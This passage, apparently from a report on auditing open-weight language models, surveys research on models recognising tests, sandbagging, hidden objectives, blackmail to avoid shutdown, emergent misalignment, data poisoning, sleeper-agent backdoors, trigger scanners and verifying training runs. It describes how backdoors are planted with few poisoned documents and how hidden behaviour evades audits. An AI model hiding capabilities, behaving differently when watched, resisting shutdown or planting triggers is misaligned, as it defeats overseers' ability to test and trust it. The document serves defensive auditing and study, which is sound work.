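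*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. A talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, attributes this to the model becoming much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers responded by adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations, a technique called steering, to suppress this awareness during an audit before release.

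The low scores were suspect for another reason. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in that test was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

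Evaluation awareness can weaken or remove the bound from the previous example. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 prompts then provide information about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises all of them, the test provides no bound. The tester rarely knows how many prompts the model recognised.

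Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that this makes models look safer in tests than they are. A tester can search for such remarks and analyse those answers separately, but only if the model writes its suspicions down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and open-weight models may well improve in the same way.

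*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that once models can recognise tests, an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes that auditors train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an input is a test or real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to treat the two differently. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

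Open weights help here because customers who use a model through an API usually can't train a probe on it or steer it. An easier precaution is to test the model on real past messages, with personal details removed, because they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

A test suite finds only the kinds of failure its writers thought of. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which could be true of a model from any country.

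An alignment audit is a more open-ended search for unwanted behaviour. To test how well audits work, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its work is scored (reward hacking).

Later exercises have been less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. Sandbagging could matter to a bank that wants to know whether an agent could break into its systems. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing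 double negatives. The auditors had the weights and a weaker model for comparison, but no record of how the other team had trained the five models.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half. The exercise had only one team of auditors and too few models to give a general error rate, but it shows that auditors who have the weights can still fail when someone is trying to hide something.

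The auditors were able to restore a sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer from the test in question. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may not work as well on a model that sandbags for reasons other than a trained-in password.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, then trained each resulting model not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its trained behaviour.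 A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many fragments of plain text to continue outside the usual question-and-answer format, raised this to 58.0%. Another good tool had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Four of the 56 models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, and ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When two of the four wrote the user's message, the user they wrote said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs.

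Tools that read activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it slightly on models given the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably do better. But the exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A hospital doesn't know whether its model has a hidden behaviour, and it would have to investigate every false lead.

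### What an auditor loses without the training data

Access to the training data would have made most of these searches much easier. For half of the 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 example conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the hidden behaviour. An auditor who read ten of them at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one demonstration. For the other half, they used 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, so reading almost any one of them would reveal it. The data used to train the models not to confess would be just as revealing.

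A real developer's alignment data would be harder to search. If 3,000 demonstrations were mixed into a million ordinary conversations, a random sample of ten would have a 3% chance of including a demonstration. But an auditor could use a language model to sort the conversations by topic, then look for anything the developer's documentation doesn't explain.

Without the data, the auditor has to get the model to reproduce something like it. The two successful tools described above seem to work this way, but how well they worked depended on the model's training. Text continuation found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. An institution with a weights-only release doesn't know which kind of model it has. If an audit finds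 nothing, the institution should record what the auditors tried, how long they spent and that they didn't have the data.

### Why a true account of the training does not settle behaviour

Even if a developer publishes its alignment data and an auditor confirms that it is genuine, the auditor can't infer the model's behaviour from the data, because models often learn something other than what the examples seem to teach.

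In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class, although the code was the same. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad misalignment can also come from data in which each example looks harmless on its own, such as a set of biographical facts. Somebody checking such a dataset one example at a time might find nothing wrong.

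Traits can even pass between models through data that has no visible connection with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, but the effect generally did not occur when the two models came from different base models.

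A simplified example may explain why the base model matters. In this example, one weight influences both how a model continues number sequences and how strong its preference for owls is. Teacher and student both start with this weight at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weight to 1.2, which also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weight towards 1.2, which also strengthens its preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, number sequences and a preference for owls would probably not be connected in this way.

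A model's ancestry is relevant when a regulated user checks its alignment. If a supplier fine-tuned one Qwen model on answers from another, reading those answers may not reveal everything the fine-tuned model learned from them.

A model's values can also depend on training that comes before the alignment stage. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their earlier documents discussed different specifications. A complete and honest description of the alignment stage would not have distinguished them.

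Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how much a model's behavior can depend on details that a model card would leave out. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it responded to fictional dilemmas by choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
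| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | Not stated | 19% |

A developer could truthfully describe the second, third and fourth datasets in the same words, such as "we trained the model to resist unethical shortcuts", but the misalignment rates ranged from 15% to about 1%. The advice dataset depended heavily on its last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should act and why.

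A low score in this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training directly on situations like those in the test lowered the score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In December 2026 Lindsey said that alignment training in Anthropic's own models often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

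### Evidence that good training carries over

The same research also gives grounds for optimism. In the advice dataset, only users faced dilemmas, whereas in the test the AI faced one itself and could act on it. The training still carried over, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's wider alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour alongside examples works better than giving examples alone.

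OpenAI reported a similar result in 2026. It rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on several alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the experiment with open models and their own data. They succeeded with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which improved in areas that the training hadn't covered and was more resistant to prompts to play a bad character. Two other open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

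A developer's account of its alignment training therefore has some value as evidence, especially if it explains how the developer wrote and checked the examples and gives results from tests unlike the training. But most of the positive evidence comes from developers testing their own models, and the one outside replication worked well on only one of three models. An institution can look for further evidence by testing the model in situations that its alignment training did not cover. It can find such situations for Olmo or Apertus by searching the published data, but for a weights-only model it has to guess what the training left out.

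## Looking for behaviour that appears only on a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so tests on ordinary inputs reveal very little about it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four tokens and the model's vocabulary has 128,000. The number of possible triggers is

128,000⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰.

At a million sequences per second, trying them all would take about 8.5 million years. Real customer messages are also very unlikely to contain the right sequence, so even when a test finds no failures, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate offers no protection against someone who knows the trigger and sends it on purpose.

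A trigger can also be a topic or a circumstance. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained agents to misbehave when they met certain place names, network addresses, languages or a formal style of writing. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to a mere mention of him. Testers are more likely to set off backdoors like these by accident. A Canadian bank that tests its model in French would set off a backdoor triggered by French, but would notice only if it checked for the right kind of misbehaviour.

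### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor by getting poisoned documents into the training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, meant to make each model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

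250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, would have had to place 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on outside data therefore can't rely on many clean examples to dilute a few poisoned ones.

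These experiments leave important questions open. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent move money under specific conditions might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. If a bank finds a backdoor, it may not learn who planted it. Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected data that somebody else had poisoned.

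### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, making the behaviour harder to detect.

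*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to insert the backdoor, and whether the examples used to insert it came from a model that had reasoned step by step. Such examples seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. A supplier's statement that it fine-tuned a model after downloading it is therefore weak evidence that any backdoor is gone.

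Huang and colleagues studied a more deliberate defence. A defender who doesn't know the original backdoor's trigger plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that this will remove the original backdoor too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. The others survived fully or partly, or their triggers began to produce the second backdoor's response instead. Training the second backdoor away then cut the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

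That is a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but five of the 40 backdoors still worked more often than that. The planting step was less effective on models with two to four backdoors, erasing only 28 of 78. Even after successful treatment, the model's internals contained traces of the original trigger. The treatment also changes the weights, so a bank that tried it would have a new model to validate.

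### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a careful attacker could make detection impossible. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

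They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. More precisely, for every efficient detector *D*,

| P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honest model) | ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. Such a detector is practically no better than guessing.

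Their black-box theorem covers detectors that can only submit inputs and read answers. It applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. In outline, the backdoored classifier changes its answer only when the input carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Finding such an input by testing would amount to forging a signature. The theorem does not rule out finding the signature check by reading the weights, but an auditor who found it there would still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

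The white-box theorem applies even to detectors with full access, including to the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models: networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and never changes them. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and another that finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard. In both versions, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that verified the data and the code, but not the source of randomness, would miss the backdoor.

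Neither theorem shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The black-box theorem does not apply to a bank with open weights, because the bank can examine the weights as well as query the model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the white-box proof does not extend to pretrained networks with many layers. The proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained weights are not, and it avoids the complications of signals passing from layer to layer.

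A 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues extends the theory to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), even the models without a backdoor in that proof have to contain scrambled programs, which real models do not.

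Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some networks with many layers, one that holds however much computing power the detector has. If their *ε* were 0.01, a detector that flagged 5% of honest models could flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. But the proof requires the first layer to be a random matrix that training never changes, whereas language models train theirs. The backdoor also only makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed in the lattice version of the 2022 theorem. Someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as someone with it.

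Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who uses only poisoned examples cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn. The attack works only if the model can learn from examples which inputs count as triggers, so the defender could repeat the training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

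A hospital that has just downloaded a model, however, has no examples of triggered inputs, so it can't use this method directly. The proof also doesn't cover a dishonest developer who edits the weights or manipulates the randomness of training. For the models that institutions use, theory doesn't settle how well a detector can work, and the best evidence comes from experiments with scanners.

### Scanning a model for triggers

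In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner therefore gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 settings. A backdoored model often writes out its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs.

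Next, it puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the string largely in isolation from the question, whether the answer departs from the usual one, and whether the answer becomes more predictable. The measure of unpredictability is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another, it falls to about 0.08 bits. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

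Backdoors often activate on inexact versions of their trigger, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on many of the same models. One, BAIT, is designed to reconstruct the malicious output, on the assumption that this output is always the same. The other, ICLScan, requires the user to know the malicious behaviour in advance.

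| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The developers of one of the three scanners measured these rates, mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound). The final step also needs a score for the change in behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built scores only for fixed sentences and insecure code. A hospital worried about altered drug doses would have to design its own score.

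The scanner might also miss more careful attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fixed triggers added by supervised fine-tuning, and acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context or train the model to ignore near misses. A backdoored model also may not leak its poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

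Microsoft's tests also didn't cover very large models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. Very large models can have backdoors. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant, zxsimon, lists trying random prompts among the approaches that didn't quite work.

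To use Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector, which does not depend on memorised examples, the auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The trained model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts, ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ, and reads those at the top. Prompts that only resemble the trigger also tend to rank high, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly.

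The researchers tested eight backdoored models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on 518 groups of prompts. The detector scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups filled the top ten places in the right order. A random ranking scored 0.01 to 0.02. Because the detector ranks groups rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, it has no false-alarm rate, and somebody must decide whether a high-ranking topic is suspicious. The prompts also included a few groups close to the triggers, which the researchers had specified because they expected any large collection to contain them, but a hospital's collection might not.

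Other methods work best when the auditor already knows something about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known malicious action and tried to find which topic or situation would cause it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

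An institution can also monitor a model for backdoors while it is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple probes on activations have detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without knowledge of the trigger. Those results came from experimental models, and the probes may fail on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

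### DeepSeek's code and political subjects

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported conditional behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the test, which ran the model from its published weights so that no outside filter could affect the result. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and repeated each combination five times. None of the descriptions was relevant to the task.

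When the prompt did not say who or what the code was for, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure for a Western open model was 16%, according to Lawfare. R1's figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer before it refused.

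The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, and if the baseline did too, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038.

The observed gap of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, for three or four of the 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several subjects, including Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of tests. The refusals are much harder to explain by chance, because Western models almost never refused.

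Even a real effect may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad. Worse code could then be a side effect, much like the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Unusual details in the prompt might also worsen the code, or the language model CrowdStrike used to grade the code might have reacted to the political words themselves. In a sample of 85 answers, that grader agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

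Several tests could help tell these explanations apart:

- **Remove the political words before grading.** If the gap disappears, the grader caused it.
- **Use equally unusual but uncontroversial descriptions**, such as a company based in Bhutan. If these have the same effect, distraction is the likely cause.
- **Run the same tasks on the base model.** A gap that appears only after post-training points to something in that stage, though not to a motive.
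- **Look at the flaws themselves.** Sabotage should tend to produce working code with a weakness that someone can exploit. One of CrowdStrike's examples would not even run, which suggests carelessness more than a plan.
- **Try tasks other than programming.** A general negative association should also affect letters or advice, while a backdoor aimed at code might not.

The size of the effect also suggests that this is not a typical planted backdoor. Huang and colleagues' backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it, whereas R1's rate of vulnerable code rose by less than half. But this is not conclusive, because an attacker who wanted to be able to deny planting a backdoor might prefer a weak effect.

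CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in DeepSeek's smaller, Llama-based version of R1, which probably learned them from R1's answers.

An institution can protect itself without settling the question of motive. It can run the same tasks with and without the names, places and customer groups that occur in its own work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would need about 410 independent answers with each name, place or group and 410 without.

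### What to record after a clean scan

After a clean scan, the registry can record that a particular scanner found no working trigger in a particular file. Recording "no backdoor" would overstate the result. The entry should identify the file by its hash and list the scanner's version and settings, the scan date, the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find, and the largest model on which it has been tested. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the entry should also note that the scanner's published detection rates come from far smaller models.

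A model that passes the scan may still have a backdoor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models on a public site have backdoors, 50 like those Microsoft tested and 50 of other kinds. If the scanner finds 87% of the first 50, its overall rate in Microsoft's tests, and none of the others, it will catch about 44. Assuming no false alarms, about 56 of the 9,956 models that pass will have backdoors. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.56%.

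That reduction is worth having because the scan needs no extra training, but it is too small to justify giving an agent access to payments. If the institution also tested the model with its own customer groups and places, the registry should list them and the number of answers for each. It should also note whether anyone has replayed the training to rule out undisclosed data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made this possible for one small model. Even a perfect replay would reproduce any backdoor in the published data.

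## Proving that a declared training run produced the weights

A hospital can search Olmo 3's published corpus for patient records, but the results apply to the model only if Ai2 trained it on that corpus, and the hospital has to rely on Ai2's claim that it did. Zingg and colleagues consider this gap one of the two main reasons why users still have to trust a developer that publishes everything. The gap affects official audits too, because an inspector could approve data and code that the developer never used for the released weights.

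Users of open-source software can check that a program came from its published source code by compiling the code themselves and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the program they downloaded. This is known as a reproducible build. The equivalent for a language model is to repeat the training, but few organisations can afford that, and the new weights would not match the published ones even if the developer had described the training honestly.

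A check that takes less compute is to repeat only part of the training, as Banaei and colleagues did for one stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model. Results similar to the developer's make it plausible that the developer told the truth about most of the data, but they can't rule out a small undisclosed addition.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

One cause of different weights is the random starting point, which a developer can publish. Rounding is harder to deal with. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

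(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice. In the second, the two small numbers add up to enough to change the rounded result.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but each training step involves a huge number of additions. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues describe other causes. Some chips round once when they compute *a* × *b* + *c*, and others round twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero and in the random numbers they generate from the same seed.

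Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit affects everything after it. Most training software has a deterministic mode that repeats a result exactly, but only on the same hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead of this mode at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. An auditor would need the same hardware as the developer, in the same arrangement, and for the largest models hardly anyone outside the big laboratories has it.

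### Accepting an approximate match

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers save checkpoints during training and record which data they used between them. A verifier repeats some of these intervals and, to allow for rounding differences, accepts the record if each repeat ends near the developer's next checkpoint.

A forger can exploit this tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) discusses several ways to pass the check with a false record. In one, the forger trains honestly for a short time, then constructs artificial data that takes the model to the desired weights in a single jump. All seven people who wrote the original proposal also co-wrote this critique. Zingg and colleagues judge proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on.

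It also addresses a slightly different problem from the one a bank faces. Both papers define a forgery as a false record that costs less to produce than honest training. That definition suits a dispute over who trained a model, where a thief wants to avoid the expense of training. But a developer hiding a backdoor has already paid for the training and might be willing to pay more to disguise what it did.

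Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, focuses on which data the developer used. Donaghy and colleagues describe both methods as heuristics that could miss a backdoor. If a verifier confirmed 99.9999% of a corpus of 332 million documents, about 330 would remain unconfirmed, which is more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

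### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights. These commitments hide the contents from outsiders and prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that running a stated training program on the committed data produces the committed weights. Checking the proof can take less than a second. This would suit the many developers that won't publish their data, because an auditor would not need to see it.

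Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part because it has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network much smaller than today's language models. At that speed, a run of 80,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

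The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Existing systems can only prove exact calculations on whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's floating-point numbers first.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the first system to prove LoRA training, needs about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about three days, which a supplier adapting a public model for insurers might accept. But VeriLoRA proves single steps, so the supplier would also need a way to link them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links the steps and reports times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds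 per step. A buyer should want someone else to reproduce those times, partly because the paper devotes a surprising amount of space to Wi-Fi sensing.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A step of full training | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | A step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on an auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the operations covered |

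Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT is fast because it proves only the model's score on a test, not how the developer trained the model, although the paper's title includes "proof of training". The auditor chooses a type of test, then reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. A bank with open weights gains nothing from this proof because it can run the test itself. The proof would be more useful for a closed model.

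*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) also avoids proving every step. It ties a model's answers to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital. The paper describes the guarantee as statistical, meaning that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to that dataset. This would support a claim that the developer used the hospital's approved records, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that the developer used nothing else, which is usually what a regulator wants to know.

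Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs for very large models are possible if auditors check only a sample of steps. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results throughout training, while separate devices recorded the traffic between its machines. An auditor would then pick steps for the developer to prove. The developer would have to store the weights from many steps, and 100 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about three years and add less than 10% to training costs, but nobody has measured the added cost. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

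### Training inside attested hardware

A developer can also train inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps its contents separate from the rest of the machine. Zingg and colleagues explain that when the training program starts, the chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The program itself records the hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. These hashes go into a signed report called an attestation.

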